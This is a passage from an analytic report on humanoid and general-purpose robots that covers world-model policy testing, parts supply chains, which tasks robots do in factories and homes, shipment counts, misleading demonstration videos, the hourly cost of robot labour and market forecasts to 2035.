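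World models can also be used to test policies, without relying on an engineer's equations. The policy receives a predicted image and outputs a movement, and the world model generates the next image from that movement. Google DeepMind tried this with its video model Veo in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). It compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks, and found that Veo could predict which versions would do better, including in unfamiliar conditions.

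This method avoids the work of building each scene by hand, but a world model can generate something physically impossible, such as a cup that follows the gripper without being held. Small mistakes can also grow over a long task because the model predicts each image from its own previous output. Another reason for caution is that Zholus and colleagues found prediction error was only weakly related to physical success on an obstacle task. Prediction is hardest during contact, which is also what dexterous policies most need to be tested on.

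Even an imperfect ranking from a simulator saves a lot of time. Measuring 20 policies with 385 physical attempts each would take 257 hours at two minutes per attempt. If a simulator first narrows the 20 policies to two, the physical tests take 26 hours. Repeated selection can favour policies that exploit the simulator's errors, so researchers need to recheck its accuracy as policies improve.

### Parts and suppliers

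Robot makers also need enough parts to supply customers and build robots for research. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey, and depend on one of the least developed groups of suppliers. An actuator typically combines a motor with a reducer, a set of gears that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Many humanoid joints use strain-wave reducers, in which a thin toothed ring flexes inside a rigid one and leaves almost no play between the teeth. Only a few companies make these reducers, and adding capacity requires special tools, precise measurement and a long customer approval process. Even fewer companies supply planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a strong push in a straight line.

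Force sensors are also hard to scale up because they need careful calibration, and touch sensors have no standard design. Motors, batteries and cameras are easier to obtain because makers of electric cars and phones already buy them in huge numbers. Suppliers of the specialised parts are waiting for large orders before they expand, but high prices keep orders small.

Hands are a bottleneck in assembly as well as in design. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September 2026 that Tesla had increased Optimus production roughly tenfold in recent months but still could not make the robots reliably at scale. TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026) puts output at several hundred robots a week, against a target of 1,000 by the end of the year. Workers still fit more than 100 small parts in the hands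 and forearms manually because automatic equipment has difficulty aligning some of them. Some new robots also need immediate repairs. KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine* notes that Tesla itself has not published these figures.

Many of the parts come from China. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts the country's share of capacity at 90% for permanent magnets, 40% for precision bearings, 40% for position sensors and 30% for power electronics. Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, reports that competition there has halved the cost of humanoid hands, although high-precision components have not followed the trend. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* likewise describes Chinese suppliers as still working to close a "precision gap".

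Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for a second-generation Tesla Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, according to Tech Digest's *Excluding Chinese parts could triple Tesla Optimus costs* (2026). RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the same two figures to an analysis cited by McKinsey. These estimates are uncertain, and second-hand accounts of the bank's research do not always agree. Live in the Future reports Morgan Stanley's total for the same robot as $55,000. Tech Digest gives China 63% of the market for mechanical body parts, whereas CIW's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* applies that percentage to the whole supply chain and gives 45% for body parts.

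Other estimates make the lower figure plausible. McKinsey estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, and Counterpoint Research estimates that the newer Optimus V3 costs more than $60,000 to make. The hands account for nearly 20% of the cost of the V3's parts. The higher figure is harder to check because no large supply chain without China exists yet. Prices outside China would probably fall if orders grew, so $131,000 better represents the cost of abruptly cutting out Chinese suppliers than the long-term cost of building without them.

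Access to suppliers also affects the pace of research. One person interviewed by Global Times said that in Shenzhen they could source about 80% of their core components within 10 kilometres. A team that can replace a broken finger or try a new gearbox within days can run more physical experiments in a year than one that waits weeks for each part.

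## What robots do in factories, warehouses and homes

Despite their clumsy hands and scarce training data, robots already do some manual jobs for paying customers. Their records on the job, unlike laboratory scores or the prices of parts, show which skills are reliable enough for daily use.

### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well robots do 14 tasks, working for Epoch AI in February 2026. They counted only autonomous robots, which sense their surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements or follow a remote operator. They judged each task by the robot that did it best, whether it was a humanoid, a fixed arm, a drone or another type.

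Each task was placed in one of five stages. At the early research stage, robots have done only fragments of the task. At the "significant limits in lab" stage, they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At the "validated in lab" stage, they have most of the required skills in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability. Pilot deployment is real use in a limited area or for limited purposes, and production deployment is commercial use with proven economic value.

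| Setting | Task | Stage in February 2026 | Best evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Over 99% reliability in warehouses |
| Industrial | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% accuracy over an hour |
| Industrial | Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Insertion into easily accessible ports |
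| Industrial | Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Keys, shoelaces and earphones, 3–5 times slower than people |
| Industrial | Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks and a person screws them together |
| Household | Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items |
| Household | Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Beds made in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
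| Household | Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Separate chores, never a whole kitchen |
| Household | Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Bags carried, but not closed or lifted out of an indoor bin |
| Household | Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Whole task done, with spills |
| Household | Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single skills, such as grilling meat |
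| Navigation | Carrying a person through a building | Pilot deployment | Self-driving wheelchairs at Narita Airport |
| Navigation | Delivering food | Pilot deployment | Paid deliveries in small areas |
| Navigation | Manoeuvring under water | Production deployment | Commercial inspections |

Robots were performing all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the other eleven tasks. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation allows larger errors. A robot can be off by 10 cm when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass.

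The tasks were chosen because they matter economically, use skills needed elsewhere, and have been demonstrated by companies often enough to assess. Requiring demonstrations probably makes robots look more capable than they are, because it excludes chores that nobody has tried to automate.

A task's stage can also depend on how it is defined. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Cable work still ranks low in the table because Rivière and Denain defined it as wiring a PC in a cramped case, which no robot had attempted. Cooking ranks low partly because they required robots to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Companies can therefore make money from robots that do a narrow version of a task, even when the general task is far from solved.

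### Reliability, speed and transfer

The figure of over 99% for warehouse picking comes from interviews with roboticists, who thought it might be as high as 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, one of these picking machines, is a fixed arm that moves items in and out of storage compartments. It works at close to human speed, in an area without people, and signals for help with items it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

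Suppose a sorting station handles 500 items an hour. At 95% reliability, 25 go wrong every hour, so somebody has to stand by. At 99%, five go wrong, and at 99.9% there is one mistake every two hours, so one person could look after many stations.

The robotics company Figure claims a 95% success rate for its humanoid at sorting packages, and filmed it working at a conveyor belt for an hour without cuts. Robots were much less reliable at precise work. Physical Intelligence's policies averaged a success rate of about 52% on its "Olympic" tasks, which include unlocking a door with a key. Google DeepMind's robot tied shoelaces in 70% of attempts on an easy version of the task, after 2,000 demonstrations, and in 40% on a messier version, after 3,000.

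Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But to match a person's eight-hour shift in that time, a robot must work at 40% of human speed. Figure's robot, at about a quarter of human speed, would do five hours' worth of human work in 20 hours, and a robot ten times slower than a person would do two. Slowness matters less in a home, because the robot can work while its owner is out.

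According to Rivière and Denain, the main bottleneck is getting robots to apply learned skills to new objects and places. Companies rarely showed that their robots could do this, and a robot that has learned to handle one lock or one set of packages may fail with another. The main exceptions came from Physical Intelligence. Its π0.5 policy, trained on data from around 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in new homes, and a later version folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. The company reported both results itself.

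Dyna Robotics had the longest record of work with cloth. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with 99.4% success and at roughly 60% of human speed. The robot therefore took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would take about a minute. Either the fold was elaborate or the 60% figure is too high. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the required quality. Rivière and Denain did not count this as a deployment for household laundry because towels are uniform, unlike a family's washing.

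### Factories and warehouses by December 2026

Package handling has the strongest case for moving from the laboratory stage to pilot deployment. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, has installed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. The robots load and unload machines and do assembly work, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a report on Counterpoint's later figures. These tasks are similar to package sorting, but not the same. In December, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept.

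Western makers describe similar work. TRT Haber reports that Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for over 30,000 cars in 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. That is about three parts per car, so the robot had a narrow job. Boston Dynamics says it has filled its 2026 production capacity for its humanoid, Atlas, which will sort vehicle parts at a Hyundai plant.

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, offers a better check on such claims because it had to publish its accounts before listing on the stock exchange in November 2026. The company says Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine sites (da Costa, *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*), or about 32 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. But its 2025 revenue was only $1.8 million, and more than half reportedly came from five robots bought by one of its investors.

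Revenue then fell to $174,000 in the first half of 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu*. Agility's next contracts are priced at $100,000 per robot per year. At that price, $174,000 would pay for three or four robots for six months.

*Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from the market research seller New Market Pitch, estimates that about 75 Digit robots are in use, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. It considers only two sites publicly verified as steady live operations, so most of the robots are probably in trials that bring in little money. One of the two sites is a warehouse in Georgia, where Digit has moved over 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) since June 2024. If that count runs to mid-2026, Digit has moved about 200 totes per working day, or one every two or three minutes of an eight-hour shift.

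Agility also has an order for 1,000 robots from one undisclosed customer, GeekWire reports. The order depends on milestones, which DonanımHaber says include working speed, uptime and accurate placement. It is therefore better evidence of what a customer wants than of what Digit can do.

Robots that pick and place items were already in production use in February, and they have since spread to shops. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Galbot and the Chinese delivery company Meituan have moved their pharmacy robots from a pilot to daily operation. A pharmacy is like a warehouse in that the owner decides where everything goes. It is unclear how far Amazon has extended its use of Vulcan.

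There is less reason to revise the verdicts on precise work. Yu and colleagues' charger policy and GEN-1 had both trained on the tasks they were tested on, and GPT-6 Astra, which had no such training, never managed to insert a plug with a physical robot. Galbot announced successful tests on CATL's production lines in March, which supports the idea that robots can do such work in a factory arranged for them. None of these results involved a cramped PC case or unfamiliar keys and locks. It is also unclear whether any robot has made progress on furniture assembly.

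Tesla's robots are especially hard to assess from outside. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Optimus would be doing "simple tasks" in factories by the end of the year, TechCentral reports. By September, Tesla was reportedly building several hundred a week. The five companies on Counterpoint's list of the largest suppliers for the third quarter were all Chinese, and the smallest of them shipped about 800 robots. Tesla would probably have made the list if it had delivered most of its output to customers, so most of its robots presumably stayed inside the company, where nobody independent can measure their work.

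### Household robots by December 2026

Several companies have moved household robots out of the laboratory, but it is often unclear how autonomous they are. In August 2026, the San Francisco startup Tau Robotics began a pilot, open to 1,000 homes, in which robots vacuum, wipe counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour (Maule, *Have your say*). By November the price was $60 an hour (*Humanoid robots are coming*, an Economist briefing republished by Hindustan Times). Maule warns that people secretly steer some "autonomous" home robots through the difficult parts, but she does not say whether this applies to Tau. If Tau's robots work without remote help, then autonomous trash removal and parts of kitchen cleaning have reached pilot deployment.

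Bedroom tidying may also have reached that stage. SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here* reports that the Chinese company UniX AI has started selling Panther, a wheeled humanoid that makes beds and fries eggs, and ships about 100 a month. Xiaomi's tests in unfamiliar homes support Rivière and Denain's view that tidying transfers to new places, but the policy still fails one time in four, often enough to annoy an owner.

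The earlier conclusion about cooking still holds. Panther prepared eggs, and a robot from another Chinese company, GigaAI, chopped vegetables in a demonstration. These are further single skills, but they do not show that a robot can learn a new recipe from a few examples. It is unclear whether laundry folding or plant watering has advanced a stage.

When a Wall Street Journal reporter tested Neo, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X, it did not complete a single task fully autonomously, SUCCESS reports. For complex chores, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot remotely and sees through its cameras. The company says Neo needs data from real homes to improve. One reporter's test is a small sample, and later versions may do better, but the result shows that it would be misleading to count every robot delivered to a home as autonomous.

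### How many humanoids do paid work

The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025, as TechNode (2026) reported in January. The bank UBS put the number at about 18,600, according to From the Trenches World Report. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites a Xinhua news agency report that Chinese makers shipped 14,400, or roughly eight in ten, which implies a world total of about 18,000, closer to UBS's figure. The counts may differ because firms disagree about which machines are humanoids.

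Shipments have since risen sharply. Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and over 38,000 in the first nine months. In August, TechNode (2026) reported a separate count of 19,100 for the first half.

Most of these robots don't replace manual labour. The table applies Counterpoint's percentages for the first half of 2026 to its total of 22,000.

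| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and data collection | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

People pay to hire some of the entertainment robots for shows, but dancing is not evidence that a robot can handle objects. Service robots often greet or guide visitors. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026. Factories and warehouses received 18%, or about 4,000 robots, and many of those were in trials. The share that regularly does paid manual work is probably well below 18%, though nobody seems to have counted it. UBS's analysts expected that in 2026 only a small proportion of robots would complete even simple tasks autonomously outside entertainment and training.

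In the rival count, "industrial and commercial" uses make up more than 70%. This could still be consistent with Counterpoint's count, because "commercial" could include robots hired for shows or reception desks.

Conventional industrial robots far outnumber humanoids. About 3.5 million were in operation in early 2024, and companies were adding 550,000 a year, according to OODA Loop's *The robot renaissance* (2024). China alone installed 295,000 in 2024 (Mora Velázquez, *El primer empleado*, 2026). The 51,000 to 57,000 humanoids shipped from the start of 2025 to September 2026 (the range reflects different counts for 2025) equal about 1.5% of the conventional robots in operation in early 2024. About 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, whereas companies install about 275,000 conventional robots in a typical six months. Almost all robot labour still comes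 from machines that do one programmed job, such as welding the same joint on every car.

### How a demonstration misleads

A company can film a robot until it succeeds and publish only that attempt. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. TechCentral cites Angelo Cangelosi, a roboticist at the University of Manchester, as saying that videos rarely show the failed attempts behind each success.

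Companies often speed up videos of robots tidying bedrooms, sometimes tenfold, and a cut can hide the moment when someone puts a dropped object back. Even when a test is reported honestly, it matters whether a person had to rearrange the table after each attempt, because a robot that needs this help cannot work unattended. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is harder to detect because the robot moves in much the same way as it does under a learned policy.

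The objects can also make a task look more general than it is. In Physical Intelligence's videos, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests the company had trained it on those particular locks. When a robot at Berkeley appeared to assemble an IKEA shelf, a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to hold.

Acrobatics are misleading for a different reason. A robot can rehearse a routine endlessly in simulation and perform it superbly, then fall over an unexpected kerb because it cannot adapt. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to The Economist's briefing. A backflip is therefore little evidence that the same robot can load a dishwasher.

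A viewer can check most of this with six questions:

1. Does the company state that nobody controlled the robot remotely, even briefly?
2. Does the video run at normal speed without cuts, and for how long?
3. How many attempts did the robot make, and how many succeeded?
4. Who put the objects back and dealt with mistakes?
5. Had the robot trained with these objects or in this room?
6. Does a customer pay for the same work week after week?

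Figure's package video does well on the second and third questions, with an uncut hour of footage and a claimed accuracy of 95%, but it showed no transfer to other types or sizes of package. Dyna's towel folding also passes the sixth, which concerns repeated payment. In *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, Shimel (2026) considers this the decisive test, provided that no hidden operator is doing part of the job. Repeated payment is strong evidence because a customer sees the failures that a video leaves out. The customer's identity also matters, as Agility's accounts show, because an investor may buy robots for reasons other than their work.

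### Whether homes or workplaces come first

The Economist argued in November 2026 that the spread of general-purpose robots will probably begin in the home. Its editorial, available in Spanish as Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), gives three main reasons. Kitchens and laundry rooms are full of simple tasks that don't require a robot strong enough to endanger people. Few people would object to a machine that loads their dishwasher, whereas workers often resist automation. Enthusiasts will buy home robots early, as they did with robot vacuum cleaners.

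Factory robots also need to be durable, according to its briefing. They may have to repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years, often in dust or grease, while a home robot can do light work for a few hours. The New York company Reflex, for example, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends.

Rivière and Denain found the opposite order in what robots already do. Manipulation works commercially where the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot, as in a warehouse, and becomes less reliable as conditions vary. Homes change constantly, and an owner would not want to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* quotes Mark Rolston, who designed a humanoid for the American maker Apptronik, as saying that robots will have to work in factories and then in grocery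 shops before they are useful at home. He expected any humanoid in a home in 2026 to get nothing done.

Homes received at most about 3% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, unless Counterpoint counted some home robots under service. That 3% is the share left after the uses Counterpoint lists. Factories and warehouses received at least six times as many robots as homes.

The two views are partly compatible, because Rivière and Denain assessed machines of every kind, while The Economist was writing about general-purpose robots. The robots with the best warehouse records, Vulcan and Stretch, each do one kind of job. A warehouse with enough of that job may never need a more versatile robot. A household has a little of many jobs, so versatility matters more there, and Rivière and Denain agree that speed and reliability on each task are less important at home. They suggest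 that reliability above 90% at laundry and cleaning could open a large consumer market.

That threshold may be too lenient. A badly folded shirt does no harm, but households would soon get rid of a robot that drops one glass in ten or falls on a child. Safety is also harder to ensure at home, where nobody can fence off the kitchen as Amazon does with Vulcan's work area. Robots will therefore probably do reliable paid work in controlled workplaces first, even if households eventually buy more general-purpose robots. Sales to enthusiasts could put homes ahead of workplaces in robot shipments before homes lead in useful work, especially if remote operators keep finishing the difficult chores.

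## Forecasts built from cost and production

Sales alone cannot show when general-purpose robots will matter to the economy, because robots can sell in large numbers before they do much useful work. A forecast has to define what counts as mattering, and the expected date shifts by years depending on the definition.

### Three measures of significance

Annual revenue is the easiest measure to track. Sales of $100 billion a year would make humanoid robots a large industry, but that is less than 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Revenue would also include sales of robots used for entertainment, such as dancing at shows.

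The share of labour hours measures work instead of sales. About 3.6 billion people have jobs worldwide, so 1% of labour hours is the work of about 36 million people. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, a robot that runs for 6,000 hours a year does three-quarters of one job at a quarter of human speed, and three jobs at human speed.

The effect on output is harder to estimate. An employer who replaces $25 worth of labour with $10 worth of robot time saves $15, and the economy gains about that much if the displaced worker finds another job of equal value. Savings of $1.2 trillion a year would equal 1% of world output. Some researchers consider a far larger effect, in which robots build more robots until physical output doubles every year or two.

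### The cost of an hour of robot work

Employers will buy robots for their labour only if it costs less than a person's. The cost of a human-equivalent hour, meaning the work a person does in an hour, is

c = [P · (1/L + u) / H + f · w] / s

where P is the robot's price, L its life in years, u its yearly upkeep as a share of the price and H the hours it runs each year. A person has to help for a fraction f of those hours at an hourly wage w, and s is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

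Goldman Sachs puts the average price of a humanoid robot in 2025 at $41,788, according to *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones* in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. If a robot costs $41,800, lasts four years, needs annual upkeep of 20% of its price and runs 6,000 hours a year, the purchase would cost $10,450 a year and the upkeep $8,360. The total is about $3.14 per running hour. The work a human does in an hour would then cost about $12.50 if the robot works at a quarter of human speed, and about $31 at a tenth.

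If a helper paid $25 an hour attends the robot 10% of the time, that adds $2.50 to the cost of each hour the robot runs. If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, the helper adds $10 to each human-equivalent hour, for a total of about $22.50. At a tenth of human speed, the helper adds $25, for a total of about $56. If the worker being replaced also costs $25 an hour, the faster robot is slightly cheaper and the slower one costs more than twice as much.

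The table starts from the faster robot and improves one input at a time by a factor of two.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $22.50 |
| Speed rises from 25% to 50% of a person's | $11.30 |
| Price falls to $20,900 | $16.30 |
| Helper attends 5% of the hours | $17.50 |
| Robot lasts eight years | $19.10 |
| Upkeep falls to 10% of the price | $19.80 |

Speed has the largest effect because it divides both the cost of the machine and the cost of the help. If the helper earns as much as the worker the robot replaces, even a free robot loses money whenever the fraction of time it needs help (f) is larger than its speed relative to a human (s). A free robot that works at a tenth of human speed and needs help 10% of the time would break even.

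Optimistic assumptions can greatly shorten the payback period. The robot at a quarter of human speed does work worth $37,500 a year. After $8,360 for upkeep and $15,000 for the helper, $14,140 remains, so the robot repays its price in about three years of its four-year life. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates a payback period of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. The robot in his calculation works as fast as a person and has no upkeep or helper. The same robot would take almost a year and a half to repay its price with the speed, hours, upkeep and share of help assumed above, and a helper who also costs $30 an hour.

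The formula leaves out some large costs. Stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, so a stoppage of a minute or two could cancel the $14,140 the robot saves in a year. Many industrial customers therefore expect 99.99% reliability. Computing power may also be expensive at first. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, allows up to $10 for it per running hour, or $40 per human-equivalent hour if the robot works at a quarter of human speed. He expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, which would make this cost negligible within six years.

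Customers pay well above the cost of the hardware, because prices also have to cover software, support and profit. Some companies rent out humanoids for about $30 an hour, according to Dünya's *Goldman Sachs pazar hedefini 6 kat büyüttü*, a Turkish newspaper report. A robot working at a quarter of human speed would therefore cost $120 for the work a person does in an hour. Agility's price of $100,000 a year for each Digit robot comes to about $67 on the same assumptions, and Digit would have to work at two-thirds of human speed to match a $25 hourly wage.

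### Bank and analyst forecasts

Goldman Sachs has forecast the humanoid market three times, with very different results. In *Humanoid robot*, published in November 2022, the bank estimated that the market would reach at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years (Electrek, 2022). This assumed that robots would fill 4% of the US manufacturing labour shortage by 2030 and meet 2% of global demand for elderly care by 2035. The bank also gave a "blue-sky" estimate of up to $154 billion in 2035 if makers completely overcame every problem of design, technology, cost and public acceptance.

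In January 2024, Goldman Sachs (2024) raised its main forecast for 2035 to $38 billion and 1.4 million robots a year, after the cost of parts had fallen by 40%. In a summary published the next month, Goldman Sachs (2024) also credited faster AI progress and more investment than expected.

The revision of August 2026 was larger still in absolute terms. Goldman Sachs now expects shipments of 75,000 humanoids in 2026, 890,000 in 2030 and 6.48 million in 2035, when sales would be worth $138 billion. Its previous forecast for 2030 was 256,000, according to El Cronista. The new main revenue forecast is close to the blue-sky figure of 2022, although the problems that the blue-sky case assumed would be solved largely remain.

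Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for humanoid robots because of better AI models, more funding, government support and companies' production plans. It expects warehouses to buy humanoids first because these are controlled spaces with varied tasks, followed by car makers, who still do much of their final assembly by hand. 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, a Chinese news report, says that about 40% of the executives Goldman surveyed expect general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years. According to iXBT's *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (2026), the bank also sees a risk that AI developers will voluntarily limit their work over safety concerns, which would slow robotics too.

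Goldman Sachs expects the average price to fall to $30,804 in 2030 and $21,349 in 2035, and the average cost of parts to fall from $27,744 in 2025 to $13,505. It expects shipments to double almost nine times between 2025 and 2035 while the price halves. The price would therefore fall about 7% with each doubling, a cautious rate compared with those seen in other industries. Todd assumes a 20% fall per doubling, roughly the historical rate for solar panels, which would bring the 2035 price below $6,000.

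Other forecasts for 2035 range even more widely. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) attributes current demand to subsidies, partnerships and small trials, and forecasts that large-scale commercial use will take off only in 2032. The bank Barclays gives a range of $30 billion to $200 billion, according to iStart's *AI gets physical*. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, gives the highest forecast. Humanoid.guide's *Roland Berger projects $750 billion humanoid market by 2035* notes that the consultancy treats some of the study's assumptions as speculative.

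| Forecast | Humanoids shipped in 2035 | Revenue in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, November 2022 | – | about $6 billion (blue-sky: $154 billion) |
| Goldman Sachs, January 2024 | 1.4 million | $38 billion |
| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | over 700,000 | about $15 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 6.48 million | $138 billion |
| Barclays | – | $30–200 billion |
| Roland Berger, 2026 | – | $300 billion (optimistic: $750 billion) |

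The forecasts from 2026 alone run from $15 billion to $750 billion, a 50-fold range. Interact Analysis and Goldman Sachs both published forecasts that imply an average price of about $21,000, so the gap between them comes almost entirely from how many robots each firm expects customers to want. Forecasters disagree even about the size of the 2025 market, which Barclays puts at $2–3 billion and Goldman Sachs at $613 million.

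Goldman Sachs's revisions are good evidence of how uncertain such forecasts are. Its main estimate of revenue in the mid-2030s grew 23-fold in less than four years. In June 2026, it expected Korean companies to make 412,000 humanoids in 2035, or 30% of world production, which implies a total of about 1.4 million. Two months later, its forecast of the total was more than four times as high. Both revisions were upward, so the bank may have been slow to recognise real progress, or its analysts may have followed investors' enthusiasm. The 2024 report warns of possible conflicts of interest, and the 2026 report recommends shares in companies that would benefit from the forecast.

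Shipments in 2026 provide an early test of these forecasts. In February, UBS forecast demand for 30,000 humanoids that year, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026). That was too low, since makers had already shipped over 38,000 by September, according to Counterpoint. For Goldman's forecast of 75,000 to be right, makers would have to ship about 37,000 more in the last quarter, more than twice as many as in the third. Different counting rules could explain part of either error.

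A later Goldman report is in tension with the August forecast. Based on a conversation with a robotics engineer on 28 October, it estimates that general-purpose robots need about 10 million hours of high-quality interaction data, according to The Tribune's *AI robotics may need 10 million hours of interaction data*. That is about a ninetieth of the gap implied by Goldberg's estimate, but still ten times the largest video collections and 500 times LingBot-VLA's teleoperated data. The report also says that manufacturing requires extreme reliability and that general-purpose AI models are better suited to less structured places, whereas the August forecast includes car plants among the first customers. Both are weak evidence, since the data estimate comes from one engineer and the sales forecast depends on abilities robots do not yet have.

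### Dates implied by Goldman's forecast

Goldman's figures show how much the choice of threshold matters. If shipments grow at a constant rate between 2030 and 2035 and each robot lasts four years, about 16 million humanoids would be in use at the end of 2035. They would do the work of 12 million people (0.3% of world employment) at a quarter of human speed, or 47 million (1.3%) at full speed. Sales of $138 billion would be about 0.1% of current world output.

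The next table extends Goldman's forecast beyond 2035 at the same growth rate of 49% a year. It assumes that every robot does 6,000 hours of useful work a year without help, and that each human-equivalent hour replaces $25 of labour.

| Threshold | At a quarter of human speed | At full human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $100 billion a year | 2034 | 2034 |
| 1% of world labour hours | 2038 | 2035 |
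| Savings equal to 1% of world output | 2038 | 2034 |
| 10% of world labour hours | 2044 | 2041 |

These dates are optimistic because most of the world's workers earn far less than $25 an hour, and many humanoids still do no manual work. The date in the last row also assumes that the growth rate holds until the 2040s.

The dates vary less than the shipment forecasts do. At 49% growth a year, raising expected shipments 4.7-fold, as Goldman did, means reaching every threshold about four years earlier. The more than ninefold difference between Interact Analysis and Goldman Sachs corresponds to less than six years. If growth continues, a forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about sales in a given year and still be roughly right about the decade.

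Humanoid shipments would have to grow 80% a year, doubling every 14 months, to get from UBS's count of about 18,600 in 2025 to Goldman's 6.48 million in 2035. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that production has recently doubled every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, more than 50 times the number on Goldman's path. But the paper warns against doing so, because the starting numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. At 30% a year, a rate that Todd says many large companies have sustained, shipments in 2035 would be only about 260,000.

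The supply of parts does not rule out Goldman's forecast of 890,000 humanoids for 2030. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think suppliers' expansion plans could raise this to between 1.5 and 3 million by 2030. Goldman's forecast for 2035 would require about 13 times the current output, unless designers find ways to use fewer reducers.

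### Wartime production and converted car plants

If robots became able to do most manual jobs, demand could rise much faster than the bank forecasts allow. Denain and Rivière therefore looked at how manufacturers responded to sudden demand in wartime. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year until the Second World War increased demand, then 2.8-fold a year. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on small piloted drones, whose production growth rose from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiplier became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

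They then suppose that robots become this capable at the end of 2027. Wartime growth rates would bring humanoid production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factories and parts, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Much of 2028 would go into building factories, which takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could instead convert existing car plants in six to ten months.

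If factories produced 5 to 10 million humanoids a year and the robots worked at full human speed, they could supply 1% of the world's labour hours in 2031 or 2032, about three or four years earlier than on Goldman's path. The end of 2027 is an illustrative assumption, not a prediction of when robots will be ready.

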